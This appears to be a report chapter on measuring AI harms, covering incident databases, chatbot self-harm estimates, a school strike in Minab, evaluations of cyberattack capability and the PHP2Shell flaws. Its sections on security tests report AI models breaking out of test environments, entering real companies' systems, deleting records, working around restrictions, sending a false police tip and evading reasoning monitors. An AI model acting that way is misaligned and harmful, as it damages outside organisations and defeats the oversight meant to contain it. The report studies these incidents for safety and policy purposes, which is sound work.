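Self-driving cars provide a rare test of news-based counts. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total mileage each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database and found almost no relation between the two monthly series, with a correlation of 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. The study also used each source separately to sort the months into phases such as "rapid expansion". The two sets of phases agreed in 15% of months, and about 10% would be expected by chance. Three of the five turning points in the official record did not appear in the database.

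Part of this mismatch is noise, because the database never had more than four such incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. Still, journalists watch self-driving cars closely, so there is little reason to expect a better match for harms they watch less. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database's monthly count was flat. Incidents per million miles seemed to fall, but the fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

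News coverage can also draw on the databases. Abraham and colleagues report that in 2026 the AI Incident Database called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model" on its blog, and that four days later the Guardian ran a headline attributing a similar claim to a study.

The OECD has tried to correct for media attention by dividing the number of incidents by the number of all AI-related events in the news. In a January 2026 talk, *AI incidents analysis and trends*, its team reported that this rate was stable, and the OECD writes on the monitor's page that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news. This correction adjusts for journalists' interest in AI but not for how much people use it. If newspapers print twice as many stories about AI companies' share prices, the share of incidents falls even though AI is no safer. The same caution applies to the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents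 and hazards reported by the media*, which sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining coverage relative to others and some are losing it, because a theme can lose share even as its number of cases grows.

A survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey provides a little evidence that doesn't depend on news reports. In it, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2025, the same share as in 2024. Among those that had any, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey had no respondents from China. The results suggest that incidents became more frequent in the firms that had them without spreading to a larger share of firms, which the database count of 362 could not show.

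### Dividing harm by use

Mengesha and colleagues propose a more general method, borrowed from epidemiology because doctors also have to find trends in patchy reports. The analyst begins with a *monitoring question* that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as harm, and what period is covered. "Are chatbots getting more dangerous?" is too vague, because two people could answer it with different populations and harms in mind.

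The analyst then estimates total harm and exposure in two periods, using the best of four tiers of evidence:

1. **Direct measurement** from an authoritative source, such as official crash reports.
2. **Proxy measures**, which means combining several partial sources. Incident databases provide a minimum here, because true harm can't be lower than recorded harm.
3. **Expert estimates** of a plausible range.
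4. **Abstention**, if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

We can only be as confident in the result as we are in the weaker of the two estimates. The question falls into one of four categories, depending on the trends in exposure and in harm per use.

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per use | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | rising | rising | urgent investigation, possibly regulation |
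| Mitigating | rising | falling | close monitoring in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | falling | rising | protection for the people still exposed |
| Receding | falling | falling | continue whatever is working |

If the data can't establish one of the trends, the question is *unclassifiable*. The categories describe only the directions of the trends, so a "mitigating" harm can be enormous and still growing.

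### Chatbots and self-harm

The main worked example is the number of conversations per year in which an American seeks support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot encourages suicide or self-harm or fails to discourage it.

The databases were of little use for this. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Two of those 12 described widespread problems rather than single events, so the estimated number of harmful conversations behind the 12 ranged from 10,000 to 110,000. The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general stories left 1 case for 2024 and 3 for 2025.

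So they worked from usage data instead:

1. They combined ChatGPT's user numbers, the share of its users in the United States (about 18%) and its share of chatbot web traffic. This gave 34 million weekly American users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
2. OpenAI had reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this figure to every week of both years.
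3. OpenAI had also published how often its models responded badly in challenging conversations of this kind. From this the researchers estimated that the default model failed about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.
4. They multiplied the number of conversations in each month by the failure rate for that month.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
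| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

(The paper gives 0.55 for the last figure, but dividing the rounded 1.7 by 3 gives 0.57.) Total harm rose, but the average conversation became safer, so the trajectory is mitigating.

To allow for error, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that true harm was probably between half and twice each estimate, and true exposure within a factor of 1.5. They drew many random combinations from these ranges. The resulting weights were 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating. Most of the unclassifiable weight was deducted from the other categories because the direction of the trend is in doubt. By their formulas, harm per conversation falls in about four out of five combinations.

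The largest assumption is that every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT. OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to 60% over the two years, so any error in this assumption affects the 2025 estimate more. Google had published no comparable data on Gemini, ChatGPT's main rival, by May 2026. If a third of the 2025 conversations took place on other chatbots, and those chatbots still failed 60% of the time, there would be about 5 million harmful responses, or 42% of conversations, which is still an improvement on 60%.

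An error in OpenAI's own figures would affect the result more. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by OpenAI's failure rates, so dividing harm by the number of conversations returns an average of those same rates. The finding that chatbots became safer per use is therefore OpenAI's finding about its own product. It may well be correct, but the user surveys and traffic data provide no independent support for it. The random draws also treat errors in harm and exposure as unrelated, although the researchers calculated harm from exposure.

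The absolute numbers are less certain than the trend. OpenAI tested its models on challenging conversations, and if they do better in ordinary ones, the estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million are both too high. The average could also hide a group for whom the danger is growing. Most prominent suicide cases in which chatbots allegedly played a role involve teenagers. Character.AI, a service popular with teenagers that offers chatbots with invented personalities, grew from 28 million to 45 million monthly users between 2024 and 2025. Such chatbots tend to agree with users, and the estimate doesn't include a separate failure rate for them. A monitoring question that covered only teenagers might show escalating harm.

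### Harms with no count of attempts

The result for self-driving cars is firmer because the American road-safety regulator collects crash reports nationwide. It recorded 537 incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million miles to 187 million. Incidents per million miles therefore fell from 9.4 to 5.4. The mitigating category gets a weight of 91%. The mileage is partly guesswork, since Mengesha and colleagues extrapolated it from industry totals and milestones that Waymo announced. Neither this rate nor the one for chatbots subtracts the harm that AI prevents, such as crashes that human drivers would have caused.

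Dividing incidents by use doesn't work for cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because we would need to know the number of attempts, and attackers don't report them. Miles driven can be counted whether or not a car crashes, but a scam email that a bank employee deletes usually goes unreported.

Even the trend in harm from AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms was unclear. Recorded data breaches at such firms fell by more than half between the two years compared, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose by about 40%. About 70% of the sector's records gave no firm size, and no source separated attacks that used AI from those that didn't. For deepfake investment scams, complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose, but it is impossible to tell how many involved a deepfake. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only about 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a public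 body or consumer organisation. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that attempts are growing faster than successful scams, which would make the trajectory mitigating, but they don't classify it on the basis of a suspicion. Wrongful arrests after mistaken facial recognition couldn't be classified either, because nobody keeps a full record of how often state and local police run facial recognition searches.

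The encouraging evidence about harm per use therefore comes from failures of products that a company can measure and has reasons to fix. There is no equivalent evidence about abuse, and safer chatbots don't necessarily mean less abuse, because a criminal can look for whichever model refuses least.

### Incidents involving children

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and took 86% of them from the OECD monitor, which shows how much the choice of source affects a count. The most common harms to individual children were to their dignity and identity (475 incidents), mostly through sexualised images and sexual exploitation. Psychological harms such as compulsive use and self-harm came next (409). The researchers attributed each incident to one main cause: the way people had designed, deployed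 or governed the product (779), misuse (297), technical failures of the model (196) or the handling of data (59). The coders agreed only moderately about causes, so Jiao and colleagues treat those figures as provisional.

Reported incidents were rare until about 2020 and multiplied after 2022. Jiao and colleagues caution that these counts reflect public reporting, not how often children are harmed. Sexual images may be the most commonly reported harm partly because parents, police and newspapers recognise them at once, whereas there is no single event to report when a child slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot.

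One of their cases also shows a problem with dividing harm by use. In Almendralejo, Spain, pupils used an app to turn ordinary photographs of girls at their school into fake nudes. The girls had never used the app. Anyone whose photographs somebody else can get hold of is exposed to this harm, so the number of users is a poor guide to the number of people at risk.

### What the law makes companies report

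California's rules for self-driving cars produce useful statistics because they require companies to report both collisions and mileage. No general law on AI requires companies to report both incidents and use. The European Union's AI Act requires the companies that make or deploy "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Makers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must report theirs to the EU's AI Office. According to Mengesha and colleagues, no official has a mandate to combine these reports or share them publicly, and the definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would call serious. The Act also requires companies to monitor their systems after release, but it doesn't specify how they should analyse the results.

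The American laws are narrower. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, apply to only a handful of companies that develop the most advanced models. They cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, and neither requires public disclosure. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required or even encouraged AI-specific incident reports.

In the United States, then, a company may have to tell officials about an event that hints at extreme risk, but it does not have to report thousands of conversations in which its chatbot gave dangerous advice. Neither kind of report would have to be made public. Even if every report were published, comparing incidents across a population would also require common categories and a common reporting system, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out.

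### Evidence for "sooner" and "more acute"

An incident record can show that a harm had begun by a certain date, but it may have begun earlier. Abraham and colleagues studied 296 deepfake incidents and found that the raw count surged in 2023. When they adjusted for Google searches and for the popularity of deepfake software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the rise began in March 2022 and persisted for the remaining 43 months of data. The earlier date is tentative because popularity among programmers is a weak guide to how many deepfakes people make.

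The databases show that AI failures and abuse are already happening on a considerable scale. They are a poor guide to economic disruption, because a firm that hires fewer beginners does not create an incident to record. They also cannot show that these harms came sooner than expected, because the AI Index contains no earlier forecast to compare with the 362 incidents of 2025.

The self-harm estimates allow a rough calculation of how acute this harm was over time. In January 2024, 0.15% of 34 million weekly users gives about 51,000 conversations a week, and a 60% failure rate gives about 31,000 harmful responses. In December 2025, 0.15% of 243 million gives about 365,000 conversations, but an 8% failure rate gives only about 29,000 harmful responses. The weekly number of harmful responses was therefore about the same as at the start, with seven times as many users. In between, it had been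 several times higher, because use kept growing until July 2025 while the failure rate stayed at 60%. Annual totals don't show this rise and fall. If OpenAI's failure rates are right, this harm was becoming more acute in the first half of 2025 but was much less acute by the end of the year.

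## Case reports of AI systems failing in use

Incident counts show that harm is happening but rarely show how it came about. Case reports explain how by reconstructing a single event from logs, court records or interviews. A good one can establish what happened, in what order, and which step could have gone differently. A single case can also refute a claim that something never happens. But case reports can't establish how often such things happen, because nobody writes up the thousands of times the same system worked, and investigators are drawn to the worst cases.

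### How AI systems come to do harm

CSET, a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University, used the AI Incident Database to identify six mechanisms by which the use of AI leads to harm.

| Mechanism | How the harm comes about |
|---|---|
| Harm by design | Somebody builds a system for a harmful purpose |
| Misuse | Somebody uses an ordinary system to do harm |
| Attacks on AI systems | An outsider tricks or tampers with a system |
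| AI failures | The system makes errors, malfunctions or is biased |
| Failures of human oversight | The person who should catch an error doesn't |
| Integration harms | An organisation uses a system in a setting where it does harm, even if it works as designed |

The first three mechanisms are intentional and belong with abuse. The others are accidental, and most real failures involve more than one of them.

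CSET also found that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to how capable a system is. Many of its cases involve single-purpose software, which policies aimed at the most powerful models don't cover. This complicates Carlini's ranking of harms by the capability they require, because a weak system can do a lot of damage if a careless organisation relies on it. But the finding is about past incidents, and simple systems have been in use for longer and in more places than AI agents, so they would account for many incidents even if agents were more dangerous per use.

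### Court decisions that did not exist

*Mata v. Avianca*, a case in a New York federal court, has an unusually complete record because the judge questioned the people responsible under oath. Roberto Mata had sued Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart, and the airline asked the court to dismiss the claim because it was filed too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research the response. The brief, which a colleague signed without checking the research, cited several decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

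Two weeks later, the airline's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find these decisions. The judge ordered Mata's lawyers to supply copies, and they filed texts that ChatGPT had also made up. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered yes. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He found bad faith largely because the lawyers had stood by the decisions after others questioned them.

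This was an AI failure followed by a failure of human oversight. Better engineering would probably have prevented it, since software can check each citation against a database of real decisions. The case is not evidence about loss of control, because the lawyers could have withdrawn the brief at any time.

Many failures at work may be of this preventable kind. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) identified 286 workplace cases among 1,256 incidents. They asked 202 workers and 197 developers which traits an AI system should have for particular tasks, such as being practical rather than imaginative. They then had a language model judge from news reports whether the system had shown the opposite of what workers wanted, and whether the incident would probably have happened anyway. By this method,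 83% of the incidents they could match to rated tasks stemmed from such a mismatch. They attributed the mismatch to developers, who tended to put speed and efficiency first, in 74% of the mismatched tasks.

The 83% figure partly reflects how the study defines its traits. One of them is precision, and almost any mistake can be described as a lack of precision. Neither a person nor a machine can easily tell from a news article what would have happened with a different product. The study is good evidence that developers often misjudge what workers need, but weaker evidence that fixing this would prevent four in five incidents.

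### The strike on a school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least two missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school had just announced that it was closing because of the war, and many parents had not yet arrived to collect their children. Airwars (2026), an organisation that documents civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger.

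The American military planned strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System software. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven combined satellite images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, then helped choose which unit should strike a target and how. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it helped the military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. That averages about one every 86 seconds, although planners may have spent longer on each target because they can prepare them in advance and review several at once.

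The military used Anthropic's Claude alongside Maven, and accounts differ on what Claude contributed. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

The press has pieced together the following sequence, largely from anonymous officials:

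1. The United States classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. It later became a school.
2. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them. The note went unseen, in part because the relevant computer systems were not connected, according to the Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises.
3. Senior officers ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency". Three sources told CNN this, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), and said that the target-development software itself contained such alerts.
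4. Maven recommended the site as a target. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes this to Bloomberg. David Petraeus, a retired general, said that he believed a person had made the final decision.

Egypt Independent reports that investigators sent their findings to US Central Command in April, and that an official attributed the delay since then to the failures going back years. The Associated Press (2026) found that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. In September, International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) described an unreleased review that listed outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. The headline goes further than the review, which reportedly named AI as one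 of several contributing factors. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not published any findings.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but others have given a similar account. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* point out that public information showed a school at the site and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. People reviewing the target with only the old information would have had little reason to doubt it. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed.

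Both accounts could be true, since software can correctly process an outdated record and recommend a school as a target. In CSET's terms, the strike would then be a failure of human oversight and an integration harm, but not an AI failure. The strike might also have happened without AI. In 1988, the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people with essentially no AI involved.

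AI most plausibly added speed in Minab. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target. If the pace led officers to skip the checks, Maven contributed to the deaths even if every calculation was correct, but it contributed much less if they would have skipped them anyway. The inquiry could help settle this by publishing how long the reviewers had and whether they saw the alerts.

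Connecting the 2019 note to the targeting system would have helped, as would blocking any target whose information nobody had recently checked. But Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that Palantir was promoting civilian protection by November.

The Minab strike is more relevant to gradual loss of control, in which people still approve every decision but have too little time or information to disagree. It was not a loss of control in the usual sense, because no AI system acted against human instructions.

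### Break-ins during security tests

In the security tests of 2026, by contrast, AI systems did things that nobody had intended. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and that one of its agents had reached Hugging Face's live systems. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. In August CNN reported that a Meta model had also hacked a company during testing, and Google later confirmed intrusions by Gemini.

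Anthropic's cases are the best documented. In each, testers gave a model a fictional scenario and told it to retrieve a secret from a target computer. They also told it that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the connection open, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports. The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests.

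Anthropic added a fourth incident in a longer assessment in September:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, then downloaded user data and deleted records.
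- An unreleased research model tested whether the internet it could reach was real and concluded that it was a replica. It entered outsiders' accounts and stopped only when it realised its mistake.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon the task and couldn't.

In the assessment, Anthropic also revised its view of the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault. They interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue, which Anthropic calls *biased reasoning*, and they pursued the task despite the harm it could do, which it calls *recklessness*.

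The main evidence comes from experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through the incident and changed what it could see. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. The outputs were therefore enough to reach the right conclusion, and something about working on the task for so long had led the model to the wrong one. Opus 4.7 responded better, going ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

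These incidents don't show how often such attacks happen in ordinary use. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and later about 481 million, but dividing the incidents by either number would be meaningless because most of those runs probably gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone. The company also built a simulated version of the situation, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Those two newer models acted only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know what they would have done to a real company.

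### Actions on live websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, described less dramatic cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal work. American government agencies ran some of these websites. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

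In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it did little damage. But Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

That step would have prevented most of the harm to outsiders during evaluations, but it doesn't make a model any more likely to stop at a restriction. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so the false tip fits CSET's finding that a system doesn't need to be especially capable to cause trouble if it has access to something that matters.

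### Failures as warnings about control

One way to read the test incidents is as an engineering problem, in which people made a mistake with the equipment and the models attacked, as they are meant to do in security tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* emphasises that the cause was not a model deciding to break out. Ross McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, says the earlier OpenAI case is more about containment than about an attacker, and thinks established security practice still decides the outcome. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents. It also found that its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably catch such behaviour.

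On the control reading, the faulty setup exposed a flaw the models already had. Isolation is supposed to protect people when a model behaves badly, so the fact that it would have worked doesn't show that the model behaved well. Two other incidents make the engineering reading less convincing. Claude went through a connection that somebody had left open, but OpenAI's models broke out of an environment that was meant to be isolated. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the model took unauthorised actions there too, so an accidental connection can't explain that case.

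Anthropic's tests of its monitors also support the control reading. One type of monitor, which examines a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. The company's checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe.

The evidence that the models aimed to escape human control is much weaker. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Some of the models tried to stop. Anthropic was assessing its own products, though it revised its first judgement to one that made them look worse. It also cites the incidents to support slower AI development, which it already favoured. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

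Bengio and colleagues describe three conditions for loss of control, which help to combine the two readings. The misconfigured tests gave the models an opening, which better engineering can close. The models were capable enough to break into some real organisations, but far from capable enough to resist a determined effort to shut them down. Their recklessness is evidence of a harmful propensity, although a narrow one. Early evidence about one of these conditions is therefore appearing alongside conventional harms rather than after them, even if a disaster never follows.

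The incidents are more worrying because people were slow to detect them. Each Claude run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and people could have stopped the model in that time if they had known what it was doing. Anthropic found the January incident only in August, and only because it was assembling transcripts for METR.

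## Experiments, security tests and crime records on abuse of AI

The models that broke into real companies during tests did so by accident, but a criminal could use the same skills deliberately. Researchers can study such abuse in advance by giving a model an attacker's task and seeing how far it gets. Crime records show how much of this ability turns into harm. In 2026, models improved on these tests much faster than recorded damage grew. The reason matters because the gap may not last.

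### Simulated company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds imitation company networks called *cyber ranges* and tells models to break into them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. Nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that it could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access.

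AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber defence, helped review the design. A model started with a connection to the network but no login. To succeed, it had to obtain the scrambled password of the administrator who controlled the research department's Windows computers. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had done this without human help in every completed run.

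| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Date of result | April 2026 | December 2026 |
| Most successful model | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Successful runs | 3 of 10 | 12 of 12 |
| Deliberately planted route in | yes | no |
| Automated protection on the computers | no | yes |
| People responding to the attack | no | no |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which implies, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% on this network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished and that the even older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50.

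Several conditions made the task easier for the models. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off, and the computers lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they did not have to take over its outward-facing computers first. In other ways, the task may have been harder than a real attack, because the network had no employees to trick and none of the forgotten old equipment that gives intruders an easy way into many companies.

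The absence of defenders is probably the most important difference, although some real organisations come close to having none. According to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026), human testers from the US cybersecurity agency took deep control of two organisations that run critical infrastructure. Only one security team detected and contained the first intrusion. Two organisations are too few to estimate a general rate, but they show that an organisation can have a security team and still not notice an attack.

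A model would need to hide from a team that does notice attacks, and there is less sign of progress on that. The security company Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 52% on evasion exercises, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85%. Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. AISI's later result seems to contradict this, but the two organisations may define "hardened" differently, and the router mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

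The low cost may matter more than the perfect score. If the same attack worked on only one real network in a hundred, an attacker who tried them all would spend about $16,800 per success, which is little compared with the ransom a large company might pay. This assumes that nobody traces the 99 failed attempts and that the attacker has a model that will comply. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attack takes many requests, so a model that refuses nine in ten would be of little use to an attacker. Open models avoid this problem for the attacker, but they are weaker.

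### How sudden the change was

A cyberattack on software takes two skills, *vulnerability discovery* (finding a weakness) and *exploit development* (turning a known weakness into a way in). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit development. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

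The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May, just after Anthropic had given companies Mythos Preview to secure their software. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Mythos Preview reported one minor flaw and four false alarms to the maintainers of curl, which had already been heavily audited and checked by other AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

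The seven-month lead over the trend line is some of the best evidence that a dangerous ability arrived sooner than expected, because a trend line is a kind of dated forecast. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, also said the institute had expected Zero Energy to withstand AI models for much longer. But these expectations were about capability, and in the spring security professionals doubted that capability would translate directly into harm. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security company Semgrep, said in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) that the alarm went beyond what anyone knew about the models' performance in the field. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that early users still had to direct the models and check their work. The Zero Energy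 result has weakened this second objection, because the models received only an objective, but Evans's objection can be tested only outside the laboratory.

### The PHP scare

Something close to such a test occurred in October 2026. An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run commands on a web server. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before administrators could install the fixes.

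Attempts to exploit PHP2Shell began on 17 October, days before the patches, and surged soon after the patches came out, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October. German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attempts.

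Researchers leave decoy servers, called *honeypots*, exposed so they can watch attackers. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that one laboratory's decoys and monitoring tools had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses by the morning of 26 October. Of those addresses, 171 had moved from probing to sending code. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoys he had deliberately made easy to attack. The security company Trail of Bits had a working attack but kept it private, and its chief executive said it succeeded against ordinary server configurations. Nobody had publicly confirmed a break-in at a real organisation. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, had linked the flaws to an attack on a European government agency but withdrew the statement two days later because it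 couldn't confirm how the intruders had got in.

On 28 October, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that hackers linked to China had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries, and had breached a network linked to the American government. Palo Alto Networks' retraction is a reason to treat early attributions cautiously, but if this one is right, hackers used the flaws to do real damage to selected targets. On 23 November, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, described another flaw that reopened the same route. By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, had asked whether the industry overreacted.

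The outcome doesn't settle that, because a serious danger looks like a false alarm afterwards if administrators install a fix in time. The flaws also turned out to be hard to exploit reliably, which was lucky for the defenders. The precautions themselves caused disruption, as Japanese banks went offline and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation limited access to their sites. AI's clearest contribution in this case was to help people who meant to fix the flaws find them. There is much less evidence about how far the attackers relied on it.

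### Attacks on record

For months, officials had been expecting a wave of attacks. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. On 3 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was still reporting record numbers of newly found flaws but no matching rise in their exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

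Both statements can be true because the attacks didn't use the newly found flaws. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. Criminals and state-backed groups were using security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The most prominent of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission. Because these tools try everything, they can find in minutes a forgotten password that a human intruder might overlook for years.

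The recorded attacks look quite different from Zero Energy, where models in the laboratory invented new techniques against good defences. Attackers mostly used AI to search faster for old mistakes. We would expect this from Carlini's argument about cheapness, since attackers have little reason to do original research while so many easier targets remain. Their current methods are therefore a poor guide to what they could do if those targets became scarce.

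The NCSC gave no figure for the rise. To identify AI use, it relied on reports from organisations that had spotted these tools, which are noisy and easy to detect. As with the incident databases, part of the rise could come from better detection. Investigators sometimes find more direct evidence. Cisco's security research group, Talos, found AI-generated instructions and attack scripts when it investigated a Chinese-speaking gang that was breaking into web servers. But a criminal who asks a chatbot for help and then types the commands by hand may leave no such evidence.

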